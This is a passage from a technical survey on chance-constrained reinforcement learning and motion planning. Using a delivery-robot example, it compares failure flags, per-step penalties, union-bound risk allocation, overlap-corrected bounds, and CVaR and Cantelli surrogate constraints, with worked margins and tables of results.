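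Shen and colleagues randomize within the episode instead. Their constraint applies anew at every safe state, and they prove that there is an optimal policy that chooses between at most two actions in each state, with probabilities that depend on the state. They call this a *flipping-based policy*. If the allowed risk is zero, a deterministic policy is enough. For training, they use a simpler version that mixes two whole policies with fixed probabilities. They train a collection of policies under different limits with existing software, then use a linear program to choose the two policies and their probabilities. The mixture beats the best single policy if the highest return a single policy can achieve is a strictly convex function of the limit around the target, meaning that it curves upward.

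Requiring a deterministic policy can also make the problem much harder to compute. Lu and Yi show this with the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The controller takes or skips each item in turn, and each item taken adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost. Nothing in the task is random, so under a deterministic policy an episode fails with probability 0 or 1. Finding the best such policy means solving the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) notes that deterministic policies under an expected-cost limit are NP-hard to optimize even with a planning horizon of two steps. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) shows that good approximations can be computed in polynomial time for several kinds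 of constraint, including a limit on expected cost.

The linear program for expected-cost limits can exactly solve the problem with the flag if failure means entering certain states, the policy is allowed to be random, and there are few enough states to list.

### Charging for each unsafe step

The chance-constrained dynamic programming of Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2015) does not use the flag. It adds up the probabilities of being unsafe at each step, which gives an upper bound on the probability of ever being unsafe. The dynamic program therefore applies the penalty λ at every unsafe step instead of once per failed episode.

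The two penalties can rank policies differently. Schmid and colleagues imagine a three-step task in which one policy becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1 and then stays unsafe. Another policy can be unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2. The first policy is safer, but if each unsafe step incurs a penalty of λ, its expected total penalty is 0.3λ, compared with 0.2λ for the second. If the policies are otherwise equal, the per-step penalty therefore selects the more dangerous one for any positive λ.

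Another comparison used a simulated vehicle that has to approach a target without crossing a forbidden area. Both methods produced policies that were safe in 90 percent of trips, but the average cost was 7,260 with the flag and 7,580 without it. The difference came from failed trips. Under the per-step charge, a vehicle that entered the forbidden area left as quickly as it could, whereas with the flag it faced no further penalty and drove straight on. In a second layout, where only 60 percent of trips had to be safe, the costs were 4,122 with the flag and 5,822 without it.

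A simulated fishery showed the same effect. The controller had to keep the fish stock above a critical level for 100 steps with probability 0.75, while catching as much as possible. With the flag, it caught 130.13 units instead of 121.69, and it tried to catch whatever was left when the stock was already in danger. The per-step method avoided repeated penalties until near the end, then crashed the stock by overfishing. Schmid and colleagues call such policies controversial, and say their formulation suits tasks that reset after each episode and in which the constraint no longer matters once broken.

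For the delivery robot, the two penalties are identical, because its trip ends when it enters the road and so can include at most one unsafe step. More generally, the gap shrinks to zero as the required safety approaches 100 percent, if some policy is perfectly safe.

### Tasks with no last step

Cordiano and colleagues extend the flag to tasks that never end. They add a second binary variable, which is 1 only at the step when the first failure happens, so its expected sum over all time is the failure probability. They also store the current discount factor in the state, because the running costs are discounted and the failure probability isn't.

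A robot with the same chance of failing at every step, however small, will eventually fail if it runs forever. To meet the limit, the chance of a first failure has to shrink fast enough over time. It could be 0.0005 at the first step and halve at each step after that, which adds up to 0.001. Cordiano and colleagues show that this is possible even when disturbances can be arbitrarily large, for example if their typical size shrinks toward zero.

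They prove strong duality by mixing policies, as in the finite case, and then alternate between finding the best policy and adjusting the penalty for failure. They also state that this process ends in a deterministic policy that is optimal and within the limit. The two-policy example contradicts this. As the penalty approaches 1,000, the best policy keeps switching between the risky one, which breaks the limit, and the safe one, which returns 6 instead of the optimal 7. Their proof assumes that the failure probabilities of successive policies converge, but here they keep jumping between 0.004 and 0, and only their weighted average approaches 0.001. A designer using this method should therefore check the final policy's failure probability and mix two policies if necessary.

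### Recklessness on rare branches

A limit set at the start of an episode can allow terrible behavior in unusual circumstances. Suppose one trip in 1,000 meets a closed path, and the robot never fails on any other trip. It could then fail every time it meets a closure and still have a failure probability of 0.001. If other trips already use up half the limit, it could fail on half of the closures. In general,

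limit on the branch = (δ − failure probability from all other branches) / probability of the branch

The same arithmetic can also make the limit stricter. Brázdil and colleagues give an example with a limit of 0.6 and an action that fails half the time. If the controller survives that action, its later failure probability can be at most 0.2, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, illustrate the problem with a lottery. A person wants to limit how often they expect to be broke before retirement. They have to save unless they win the lottery, because buying a yacht would break the limit. If they win, the best policy is to squander the money, since winning is so unlikely that going broke afterward hardly affects the average. This plan is *time-inconsistent*, because someone who applied the original limit again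 after winning would save instead. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time-consistent if, at every stage, the rest of it is still optimal given what has happened so far.

One advantage of the original plan is that it applies the same penalty for failure everywhere. In the two-policy example that penalty is 1,000, so the robot would accept certain failure on a rare branch only if doing so earned at least 1,000 points there, when an ordinary trip earns 6 or 10. The main danger is a limit that is looser than ordinary trips require. If ordinary trips never fail, failure may carry no penalty until the whole allowance is used up, and the robot will take any gamble that raises its average return when it meets a closure.

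However rare closures are, gambling at one still endangers a pedestrian beside the closed path. The obvious remedy is to require q_k(x) ≤ δ in every state the robot can reach, so that the rest of the trip always has a failure probability of at most 0.001. The loss in average reward can be small. If gambling at a closure would earn 5 points on average and turning back earns nothing, the rule loses 5 points on one trip in 1,000, or 0.005 points per trip.

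The stricter rule lowers the average return much more when the risk lies on a common branch. Suppose one trip in ten reaches a difficult crossing where the robot fails 1 percent of the time, and no other trips fail. The overall failure probability is exactly 0.001, which meets the limit at the start. At the crossing the failure probability is 0.01, so the stricter rule makes the robot turn back. If a delivery is worth 10 points, the average return falls from 9.99 to 9.

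The stricter rule may also be impossible to meet. Chong and colleagues discuss an example, published by Haviv in 1996, in which the system must spend at most 12.5 percent of its time in bad states. With probability one half, the system enters a region where it spends 20 percent of its time in bad states under any policy, so no policy can meet the limit on every path. Chong and colleagues suggest applying the limit only where a decision can still make a difference. Brázdil and colleagues instead fall back on the lowest risk that seems achievable, as they do when no policy meets the original target.

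Other methods carry an adjusted limit forward. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) derives a "risk-to-go" that makes the best policy time-consistent and resolves Haviv's example. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* restores consistency by letting decisions depend on the state's probability distribution as well as the state itself. But making a plan consistent doesn't necessarily make it safer on a rare branch. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* shows that if no other policy uniformly beats a given policy, one can construct step-by-step risk measures under which that policy is time-consistent.

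Separate limits can also make planning faster. In *Vulcan*, Ayton and Williams (2018) derive a condition that applies to each history of states on its own and guarantees that the whole episode stays within the limit. A planner can then search promising histories without listing every state. Their method ran tens to hundreds of times faster than linear programming, with an average loss of a few percent, and solved a problem with more than 10 trillion states in three minutes.

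## Dividing the allowed failure probability with the union bound

The exact methods have to track whether the trip has already failed, and most of them also have to go through every state one by one. That is impossible for a robot whose position, speed and heading are continuous. Its designer may still be able to calculate the chance that the robot is in the road at each step. By the union bound, the chance that it is in the road at any of the trip's 100 steps is at most the sum of those 100 chances.

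### One limit for each step

Let A_t be the event that the robot is in the road at step t, and let N be the number of steps it spends there in one trip. N is at least 1 on a failed trip and 0 on any other, so 1_F ≤ N. Averaging both sides gives

p ≤ E[N] = P(A_1) + P(A_2) + … + P(A_100)

The right-hand equality holds because N is a sum of 100 indicators, and the average of each indicator is the probability of its event. The resulting bound, called *Boole's inequality* or the union bound, holds whether or not the steps are independent.

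The designer can therefore give each step its own allowance δ_t, with the allowances adding up to at most δ, and require P(A_t) ≤ δ_t at every step. If every step meets this requirement, then p ≤ δ. The designer can also divide δ among hazards. With a road on one side and a canal on the other, there are 200 allowances instead of 100, one for each hazard at each step.

A reinforcement learner doesn't need to divide δ into separate shares. The requirement E[N] ≤ δ is an expected-cost constraint with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, so any algorithm for constrained MDPs can work with it. Chen and colleagues write the same constraint as a minimum on the average fraction of safe steps. The constraint allows every division of δ, including the best one, because if a policy's per-step probabilities add up to at most δ, those probabilities are themselves a valid set of shares. Explicit shares matter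 mainly for planners that need a fixed margin at each step.

Only failed trips contribute to N, so

E[N] = p · E[N | F]

The union bound overstates the failure probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in a failed trip. If the trip ends as soon as the robot enters the road, that number is 1 and the bound is exact. But then P(A_t) is the probability that the robot first enters the road at step t, which depends on all the earlier steps. Planners usually calculate the distribution of the robot's position at step t as if it kept driving after entering the road, because that distribution is much simpler. In that calculation, a failed trip can contain up to 100 unsafe steps.

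### Why lasting errors make the margin too wide

An equal split gives each of the robot's 100 steps an allowance of 0.001/100 = 0.00001. If the sideways error at each step is normal with standard deviation σ, the margin must be at least

m = Φ⁻¹(0.99999) · σ ≈ 4.265σ

or 4.27σ, rounding up. With σ at 10 centimeters, that is about 43 centimeters.

Suppose first that the robot gets a new, independent error at every step, as it might from gusts of wind. With this margin, it fails with probability 1 − 0.99999^100 ≈ 0.0009995, which is almost exactly the target. An exact calculation would narrow the margin by only about a hundredth of a millimeter.

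In the base version of the example, one error lasts for the whole trip, so the robot is in the road at all 100 steps or at none. With the equal split, it fails with probability 0.00001, a hundredth of what the designer allows, and the margin is 38 percent wider than the exact value of 3.09σ. With the reward used earlier (1 point per delivery, minus 0.01 for each σ of margin), the extra width lowers the average return by about 1.1 percent, compared with 0.15 percent for the limit itself.

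In an intermediate case, the robot gets a new error every ten steps, so it has ten chances to fail per trip and needs a margin of 3.72σ. The equal split then gives a margin 15 percent wider than necessary.

The loss comes from positive dependence, meaning that a robot in the road at one step is more likely than usual to be there at others. A large number of steps alone doesn't cause it. Over 1,000 steps, an equal split gives a margin of about 4.75σ. The robot needs almost exactly that margin if the errors are independent, but only 3.09σ if a single error lasts through every step. Choosing a shorter time step can also cause the loss. Checking the robot's position every tenth of a second instead of every second multiplies the number of steps by ten, which widens the margin even though the error barely changes between checks and the robot is no more dangerous.

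### How much return the budget can lose

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on what the unsafe-step budget costs:

P̂* ≤ P* ≤ P̂* + λ̂* · δ · T/(T+1)

Here P* is the highest return that any policy can achieve under the chance constraint, and P̂* is the highest return under the budget E[N] ≤ δ. T is the number of the last step, counting from 0, so a 100-step trip has T = 99. The multiplier λ̂* comes from the dual of the budget problem and measures the return given up per unit of average safety, where an average of 1 means that every step is safe. One unsafe step lowers that average by 1/(T+1), which corresponds to a return of μ = λ̂*/(T+1). P̂* is at most μδT below P*.

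The left inequality holds because every policy within the budget also meets the chance constraint. The right inequality uses the fact that a failed trip has at most T+1 unsafe steps. A policy that meets the chance constraint therefore averages at most δ(T+1) unsafe steps per trip, so a budget of that size would admit it. For the robot, the budget would rise from 0.001 to 0.1 unsafe steps per trip. Strong duality holds for expected-cost budgets, so increasing the budget by δT, from δ to δ(T+1), can raise the return by at most μδT, where μ is the multiplier on the original budget.

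The theorem's bound on the loss can be very loose. In the example with one lasting error, the penalty is about 2.2 points per unsafe step, so the theorem bounds the loss at 0.22 points, while the actual loss is 0.011 points.

It can also be exact. Recall the choice between a risky policy that returns 10 and fails with probability 0.004, and a safe one that returns 6 and never fails. Suppose these are two routes and the robot picks one at random at the first step. The best mixture under the chance constraint returns 7. What the budget allows depends on how long the robot stays in the road when it fails:

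| Unsafe steps per failed trip | Best return under the budget (P̂*) | Theorem's upper limit | Best return under the chance constraint (P*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 106 | 7 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 16 | 7 |
| 100 | 6.01 | 7 | 7 |

The share of the budget lost ranges from zero in the top row to the maximum the theorem allows in the bottom row. We can't tell from the theorem in advance which case applies because it doesn't include the average length of a failure, E[N | F].

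The designer also learns λ̂* only after solving the budget problem. Chen and colleagues assume that the policy class can represent any policy, and note that a neural network that comes close adds a small error. They suggest that a stricter target narrows the gap between the two problems, which is proportional to δ, but caution that λ̂* also depends on δ. For the robot with one lasting error, a target a thousand times stricter lowers the theorem's limit only from 0.22 to 0.17 points, because λ̂*, the penalty for an unsafe step, rises almost as fast as δ falls.

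### Moving the allowance to where it helps

Suppose 80 of the robot's 100 steps cross a wide square, several meters from any traffic, and 20 run beside the road. An equal split assigns 0.0008 of the 0.001 allowance to steps where the robot has practically no chance of failing. If the designer gives the whole allowance to the 20 roadside steps, each gets 0.00005 instead of 0.00001, and the margin there falls from 4.27σ to 3.89σ.

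Ono and Williams (2008), in *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, call this *risk allocation*, and tested it on depth planning for an underwater vehicle. A second paper from the same year, by Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, treats linear systems with normal errors. In these systems the designer can calculate the spread of the position at each step before choosing any steering commands, because the commands shift the average position but not the spread around it. With a fixed share δ_t, the chance constraint at step t becomes an ordinary limit on the average position:

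planned position ≤ edge of the road − σ_t · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ_t)

where σ_t is the spread at that step. If the cost to be minimized is linear, the whole planning problem is then a linear program.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide δ equally among the steps.
2. Convert each share into a margin and find the best plan within those margins.
3. Find the *active* steps, where the plan runs right up against its margin. The rest are inactive, and their actual risk is below their share.
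4. Lower the share of each inactive step to α times its present value plus 1 − α times its actual risk, where α is between 0 and 1.
5. Divide the allowance this frees equally among the active steps, and go back to step 2. Stop when the cost no longer changes, or when all steps are active or all are inactive.

With α = 0.7, the first round cuts each of the 80 shares in the square from 0.00001 to 0.000007. That frees 0.00024, so each of the 20 steps beside the road gets 0.000022 and its margin falls to about 4.09σ. Further rounds bring it toward 3.89σ. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ayton and Levine, 2016), a teaching note with pseudocode, uses the example of a racecar with a 0.1 percent limit on its probability of crashing. The algorithm lets the car drive close to the inside of a corner, where a little risk saves a lot of time, and keeps it farther from the walls elsewhere.

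No round can make the plan worse, because the old plan is still allowed. Each round takes only unused allowance from the inactive steps, and giving it to the active steps only loosens their limits. Ono and Williams also prove that choosing the shares is a convex problem if the cost is convex and δ is at most 0.5, so a general-purpose method can find the best shares. Their own algorithm is much faster but may stop before finding them, because a division can make every step active without being optimal.

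For example, suppose all 100 steps run beside the road, but σ is 10 centimeters on half of them and 20 on the other half. Every step is active from the start, so the algorithm stops at the equal split. If the cost is proportional to the total margin, the best division gives the noisier steps about twice the allowance of the others. But this reduces the average margin by only 0.3 percent, from 64.0 to 63.8 centimeters, because with normal errors even doubling a step's allowance narrows its margin only slightly. Reallocation helps most when many steps use little of their allowance.

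Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on 237 random problems. A vehicle moved along a line between two walls for ten steps, with a total failure probability of at most 0.05, while using as little control effort as possible:

| Method | Average cost | Computing time | Actual failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.0906 | 0.33 s | 0.0378 |
| Particle control | 0.0959 | 212.2 s | 0.0281 |
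| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.3502 | 0.05 s | below 0.00001 |

Risk allocation cut the cost by 74 percent compared with the ellipsoidal method. The ellipsoidal method draws a region around the plan that contains the whole sequence of errors with the required probability, and keeps all of that region safe. The method is extremely cautious when there are many steps. For the delivery robot with 100 independent errors, it would require a margin of about 12.2σ. Particle control, which plans against a random sample of possible errors, took over 600 times as long as risk allocation in this comparison.

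The experiment didn't include an equal split, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from making the shares unequal and how much from using the union bound at all. The vehicle failed in 3.78 percent of runs, which left about a quarter of the allowed 5 percent unused. Some of that gap is probably due to the union bound counting the same run's failure at more than one step. The random disturbances accumulate, so a vehicle that has drifted past a wall's boundary at one step is likely to still be past it at the next.

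Later work has applied risk allocation to more kinds of constraints. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) also assigns a share of the allowed failure probability to the event that a large error makes the controller command more than the motors can deliver. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) optimizes the shares in covariance steering, which plans the spread of the system's states as well as their average. Earlier work on covariance steering had fixed the shares in advance to keep the problem in a standard convex form.

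Equal splits are still used for much the same reason. Koh, Bang and Han (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds*, limit the probability that a system leaves the region where their approximation of its dynamics is valid. They divide the allowed probability equally among the steps. They acknowledge that this is conservative, but it saves one decision variable per step and keeps each subproblem convex.

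### Replanning during the trip

*Model predictive control* plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, then plans again from the new state. Fixing the shares of the allowed failure probability before the trip works poorly with this method because the dangerous steps change as the robot moves. A controller with fixed shares allots as much failure probability to an obstacle 50 meters away as to one it is about to pass.

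In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) have the controller choose new shares each time it plans, along with how strongly it will correct errors along the way. The strength of correction affects the spread σ_t, so both factors in the margin σ_t · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ_t) depend on the controller's choices, which makes the problem nonconvex. A common approach alternates between improving the shares and improving the feedback, but it isn't guaranteed to reach even a local optimum. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg instead prepare a set of feedback rules beforehand and have the controller pick one. They also replace Φ⁻¹ with a slightly pessimistic approximation that commercial solvers can handle.

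In their simulation, a vehicle crossed a bounded area under random disturbances, planning ten steps ahead with 125 feedback rules to choose from. Their fastest version averaged 0.31 seconds per plan, compared with 1.40 seconds for solving a separate problem for each rule. With an obstacle, the times were 0.35 and 224 seconds. The simulated vehicle moves in steps of 0.1 time units. If those units are seconds, even the fastest version would be too slow to replan at every step.

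The limit in that simulation applies to each ten-step plan, and every new plan starts with a fresh allowance. A long trip can therefore fail more often than any one plan permits, as with the moving windows of Shen and colleagues. To limit the failure probability of the whole trip, a designer could have the controller track a single allowance. The controller starts with 0.001, plans the rest of the trip within whatever remains, and after each step deducts the share that the plan gave to that step. The deductions never total more than 0.001, so by the union bound, the trip's failure probability is at most 0.001.

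This works only if the controller can always find a plan within the remaining allowed failure probability. A gust may push the robot so close to the road that no such plan exists. *Recursive feasibility* is the guarantee that if a feasible plan exists now, another will exist at the next step, and Marques Barbosa and Löfberg don't address it.

### Using the overlap between steps

When an error persists across steps, the union bound requires a larger margin than necessary, however δ is divided. If all 100 steps are equally exposed, the equal split is the best one, and it still requires a margin of 4.27σ when 3.09σ would be enough.

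The union bound can't be improved without more information. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) shows that for any set of individual probabilities that sum to at most 1, the events can be related in a way that makes the bound exact. In our example, the bound is exact if the robot is never in the road at two steps of the same trip. A designer who knows only the per-step probabilities can't rule this out, so a tighter bound requires some information about how these events overlap.

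Baker and Toomey (2016), in *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, use the probability that all n events happen together. The sum counts such an outcome n times, so they subtract the n − 1 extra counts:

p ≤ P(A_1) + … + P(A_n) − (n − 1) · P(all n events occur)

They developed this for voltage limits in a power grid, where a sunny day can push many points over the limit at once. They estimate the last probability from a small number of samples. The formula is exact for the robot with one lasting error. But if the error changes even once during the trip, the robot will almost never be in the road at all 100 steps, and the correction is nearly zero.

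Estimating the correction is also risky when failures are rare. Suppose one error lasts the whole trip and the robot fails with probability 0.002, twice the target. The per-step probabilities add up to 0.2, and subtracting the true correction of 99 × 0.002 = 0.198 gives the correct answer, 0.002. If the designer overestimates the probability of the joint event by just over half a percent, the formula gives less than 0.001 and the policy passes. With a small sample, probably no trip fails, so the estimated correction is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary union bound.

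If the designer can work out the errors' full covariance (how strongly the errors at each pair of steps vary together), they can instead use the method from *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard, 2019). It breaks correlated normal errors into independent components, limits each component separately and multiplies the probabilities. This gives a margin of 3.09σ for a single lasting error and the correct margin for fully independent errors. Li and colleagues report that the method was less conservative than the union bound in two control examples, but it can be more conservative, because it adds up the components' margins as though all could be at their worst together. For two steps whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, it requires a margin of at least 4.3σ at both steps, while an equal split of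 the allowed failure probability needs only 3.29σ.

Other bounds use the overlaps between pairs of steps. Salako credits early versions to Kounias and to Dawson and colleagues, and a graph-based method for computing them to Hunter. The simplest version uses only neighboring steps:

p ≤ [P(A_1) + … + P(A_100)] − [P(A_1 and A_2) + P(A_2 and A_3) + … + P(A_99 and A_100)]

The right-hand side is the expected number of times the robot *enters* the road. It counts every unsafe step, then subtracts those that immediately follow another unsafe step, leaving only the first step of each visit. Every failed trip has at least one entry, so the probability of failure is at most this expected number. Hunter's method selects which pairs to subtract, so it can give a tighter bound when the strongest overlaps are between steps that aren't neighbors.

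For the delivery robot, counting entries recovers the whole loss in all three versions of the example:

| How often the error changes | Margin needed | Union bound, equal split | All-steps overlap | Neighboring overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 4.27σ | 4.27σ | 4.27σ | 4.27σ |
| Every ten steps | 3.72σ | 4.27σ | 4.27σ | 3.72σ |
| Never | 3.09σ | 4.27σ | 3.09σ | 3.09σ |

A planner needs the joint distribution of the robot's position at each pair of neighboring steps, and if it assumes too strong a correlation, the margin will be too narrow. A reinforcement learner can get the same benefit without estimating any correlation, by assigning a cost of 1 to each move from a safe state into an unsafe one instead of to each unsafe step. A trip that starts in the road also counts as an entry. The result is still an expected-cost budget, and the learner only has to remember the previous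 state.

The entry count overstates the number of failures when a robot enters the road more than once in a trip. A trip with five entries adds five to the count, although it is only one failure. Counting only the first entry would make the budget exact, but the learner would then need the flag that records whether the trip has already failed.

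## Replacing the probability with CVaR, moment bounds and other surrogates

Every constraint so far treats a trip as either failed or safe, so a robot that stops two centimeters short of the road counts the same as one that stays a meter away. Recording a loss L for each trip keeps more information. Here, L is the distance past the road's edge at the trip's worst moment, called M earlier, and is negative if the robot never reaches the edge. A trip fails when L exceeds a threshold d, here 0. The designer can then limit some other property of L that is easier to optimize than the probability of exceeding d. Such a limit is a *surrogate constraint*, and it is *safe* if every policy that satisfies it has p ≤ δ.

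### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The *value at risk*, or VaR, is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most δ:

VaR_δ(L) = min { z : P(L > z) ≤ δ }

If the robot's VaR at δ = 0.001 is −4 centimeters, it comes within 4 centimeters of the road on at most one trip in 1,000. Geng and Xie point out that requiring VaR_δ(L) ≤ d is the same as imposing the chance constraint, so writing the constraint in terms of VaR does not by itself make the problem easier.

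The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction δ of trips. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that it can be computed as a minimum, a formula that Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, brought into reinforcement learning with constraints:

CVaR_δ(L) = min over ν of { ν + E[(L − ν)⁺] / δ }

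Here (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the losses 1, 2, …, 10 are equally likely and δ is 0.2. The worst fifth is 9 and 10, which average 9.5. With ν = 8, the formula gives 8 + 0.3/0.2 = 9.5, while ν = 5 gives 12.5. Setting ν to the VaR, which is 8 here, always minimizes the formula.

For any fixed ν, the formula contains only an ordinary average, so a learner can treat ν as one more number to adjust. Chow and colleagues update ν, the policy and the penalty λ together, raising ν when more than a fraction δ of trips exceed it and lowering it when fewer do. They prove that this converges to a locally optimal policy.

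A CVaR of at most d guarantees p ≤ δ. To prove this, let ν be the minimizing value. Rearranging CVaR_δ(L) ≤ d gives

E[(L − ν)⁺] ≤ δ(d − ν)

The left side can't be negative, so ν is at most d. If ν equals d, the average excess over d is zero and the policy never fails. If ν is less than d, every failed trip exceeds ν by more than d − ν, so failed trips alone contribute at least (d − ν) · P(L > d) to the left side. Therefore

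(d − ν) · P(L > d) ≤ δ(d − ν)

and dividing by d − ν gives P(L > d) ≤ δ.

This is Markov's inequality applied to the part of the loss above ν. For costs that are never negative, the Markov budget E[C] ≤ δd is the same condition with ν fixed at 0. CVaR uses the ν that gives the tightest bound, so every policy that meets the Markov budget also meets the CVaR limit, and usually many others do too. The policy that always spends 5 seconds near the road, which violated the Markov budget, has a CVaR of 5 seconds and meets the limit of 10.

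### A convex function above the step

CVaR is one case of a general recipe that Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro published in 2006. The failure probability is the average of a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 when the loss passes d. Optimizers handle a step badly because it is flat everywhere except at the jump. The recipe replaces it with a convex function ψ that is never negative and is at least 1 wherever its input is zero or more. For any scale t > 0,

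P(L > d) ≤ E[ψ((L − d)/t)]

If the right side is at most δ, so is the failure probability. The designer can choose the t that makes the right side smallest.

The simplest choice is the hinge ψ(z) = (1 + z)⁺, which is zero for z ≤ −1 and rises linearly after that, reaching 1 at z = 0. Substituting ν = d − t then turns the condition into exactly CVaR_δ(L) ≤ d.

No other convex ψ allows more policies than the hinge, which gives CVaR. Because ψ is convex and at least 1 at z = 0, it lies on or above some line 1 + az. It is also never negative, so it lies on or above the hinge (1 + az)⁺, and the slope a only changes the scale t. (If a is zero, ψ is at least 1 everywhere and the bound is useless.) An exponential ψ is therefore more conservative than CVaR, but it can be easier to calculate when the loss is a sum of independent errors, because the average of the exponential is then a product of separate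 averages, one for each error.

In classical planning, convexity lets a solver find the best plan. Most of this benefit disappears when the policy is a neural network, because the loss isn't a convex function of the network's weights. The surrogate still provides a training signal that changes gradually as the robot gets closer to the road.

### Why the loss has to be graded

CVaR adds nothing if the loss is just the failure indicator 1_F. If p is at most δ, the worst fraction δ of trips contains all the failures, and they make up a share p/δ of it. If p is larger, that fraction contains nothing but failures. So

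CVaR_δ(1_F) = min(1, p/δ)

This CVaR is below 1 exactly when p < δ, so limiting it is the original chance constraint on a different scale. It also stays at 1 whenever p > δ. A policy that fails on 2 trips in 1,000 and one that fails on every second trip both have a CVaR of 1, and a small improvement to either policy does not change it.

The loss also has to vary among *safe* trips. Many benchmarks give safe steps a cost of 0 and unsafe steps a positive cost. If the robot's designer did this and kept d = 0, the CVaR constraint would require a policy that never fails, because a single failure would raise the average loss of the worst fraction above zero. With a signed distance, a trip that ends 5 centimeters short of the road can offset one that goes 5 centimeters over.

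### Margins for the robot

In the base version of the example, the loss is the sideways error minus the margin, L = e − m. The average of the worst 0.1 percent of errors is

φ(3.09) / 0.001 · σ ≈ 3.37σ

where φ is the standard normal density. The CVaR constraint therefore requires a margin of 3.37σ, compared with the exact 3.09σ. If σ is 10 centimeters, the difference is less than 3 centimeters. The robot then fails on about 4 trips in 10,000 instead of 10, and its average return falls by about 0.2 percent.

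L measures the worst moment of the trip, so an error that lasts through many steps doesn't widen this margin. It did widen the margin under the union bound, which required 4.27σ. If the robot instead gets a fresh error at every step, CVaR requires the wider margin, about 4.48σ, while the union bound's 4.27σ is almost exact.

A designer might know only the average loss μ and its standard deviation s. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also known as *Cantelli's inequality*, holds for any distribution with those values, as long as μ is below d:

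P(L > d) ≤ s² / (s² + (d − μ)²)

For the robot, μ is −m and s is σ, so the right side falls to 0.001 only when m reaches √999 · σ, or about 31.6σ. That is more than 3 meters, and it lowers the average return by 29 percent.

The margin has to be this wide to cover the worst possible distribution. For example, the error might be 31σ on one trip in 962 and slightly negative on all the others. Its standard deviation would still be σ, but a robot with a margin of 30σ would fail on one trip in 962, which is more often than the target allows.

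Cantelli's inequality follows in the same way from the parabola ψ(z) = (1 + z)², with the scale t chosen to give the tightest bound. The hinge, which gives the CVaR limit, is the least restrictive convex choice of ψ, so every policy that meets the Cantelli limit also meets the CVaR limit.

Real position errors often have heavier tails than the normal distribution. The table adds a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation σ:

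| Constraint | Margin, normal error | Failures per 1,000 trips | Margin, heavy-tailed error | Failures per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.09σ | 1 | 5.90σ | 1 |
| CVaR | 3.37σ | 0.4 | 8.90σ | 0.3 |
| Cantelli | 31.6σ | practically 0 | 31.6σ | 0.007 |

CVaR leaves more than 60 percent of the allowed failures unused in both cases, but the effect is much larger when the tail is heavy. The margin is then 51 percent wider than necessary, compared with 9 percent for the normal error, and the average return falls by 3.1 percent. With a heavy tail, the worst trips are far worse than those at the edge of the worst fraction, and CVaR includes them all in its average.

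The guarantee also depends on using the right distribution. If the designer assumes a normal error and calculates a CVaR margin of 3.37σ, but the true error is heavy-tailed, the robot fails on 5 trips in 1,000. The Cantelli margin would have been enough for either distribution.

### Training with the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, use Cantelli's inequality to train a policy. They later retitled the paper *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. With C for the total cost of an episode, and μ and s for its mean and standard deviation, their constraint is equivalent to

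μ + s · √((1 − δ)/δ) ≤ d

The learner needs an estimate of the variance, which depends on the average of C². Adding the cost so far, y, to the state lets the learner treat C² as a sum of per-step costs. Without discounting, a step with cost c raises the squared total by c² + 2yc. If the robot incurs a cost of 2 and then 3, the steps contribute 4 and 9 + 12 = 21, which add up to 25, or 5².

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), an existing algorithm for expected-cost budgets, can then train the policy. CPO keeps each new policy close to the last one so that it can predict how the update will change the return and the cost. Tangri and Calliess bound how far a single update can overshoot the Cantelli limit, but the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount factor γ of 0.99.

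The inequality doesn't apply when the average cost μ is above d. The squared gap (d − μ)² grows as μ rises further, so a very bad policy can appear to satisfy the constraint. When μ is above d, the algorithm therefore switches to limiting the average cost until it is back below d.

Variance is an awkward measure of danger because it also counts trips that go unusually well. Suppose again that a trip fails if the robot spends more than 10 seconds near the road, with δ = 0.001. A policy meets a constraint if the number in that column is at most 10:

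| Time near the road | VaR | CVaR | Cantelli | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds on every trip | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 0 or 5 seconds, equally often | 5 | 5 | 81.5 | 2,500 |
| 60 seconds on 1 trip in 2,000, otherwise 0 | 0 | 30 | 42.4 | 30 |

The second policy is at least as safe as the first on every trip, yet it violates the Cantelli constraint while the first satisfies it. Training under this constraint could therefore favor a policy that wastes time near the road to make its trips more alike.

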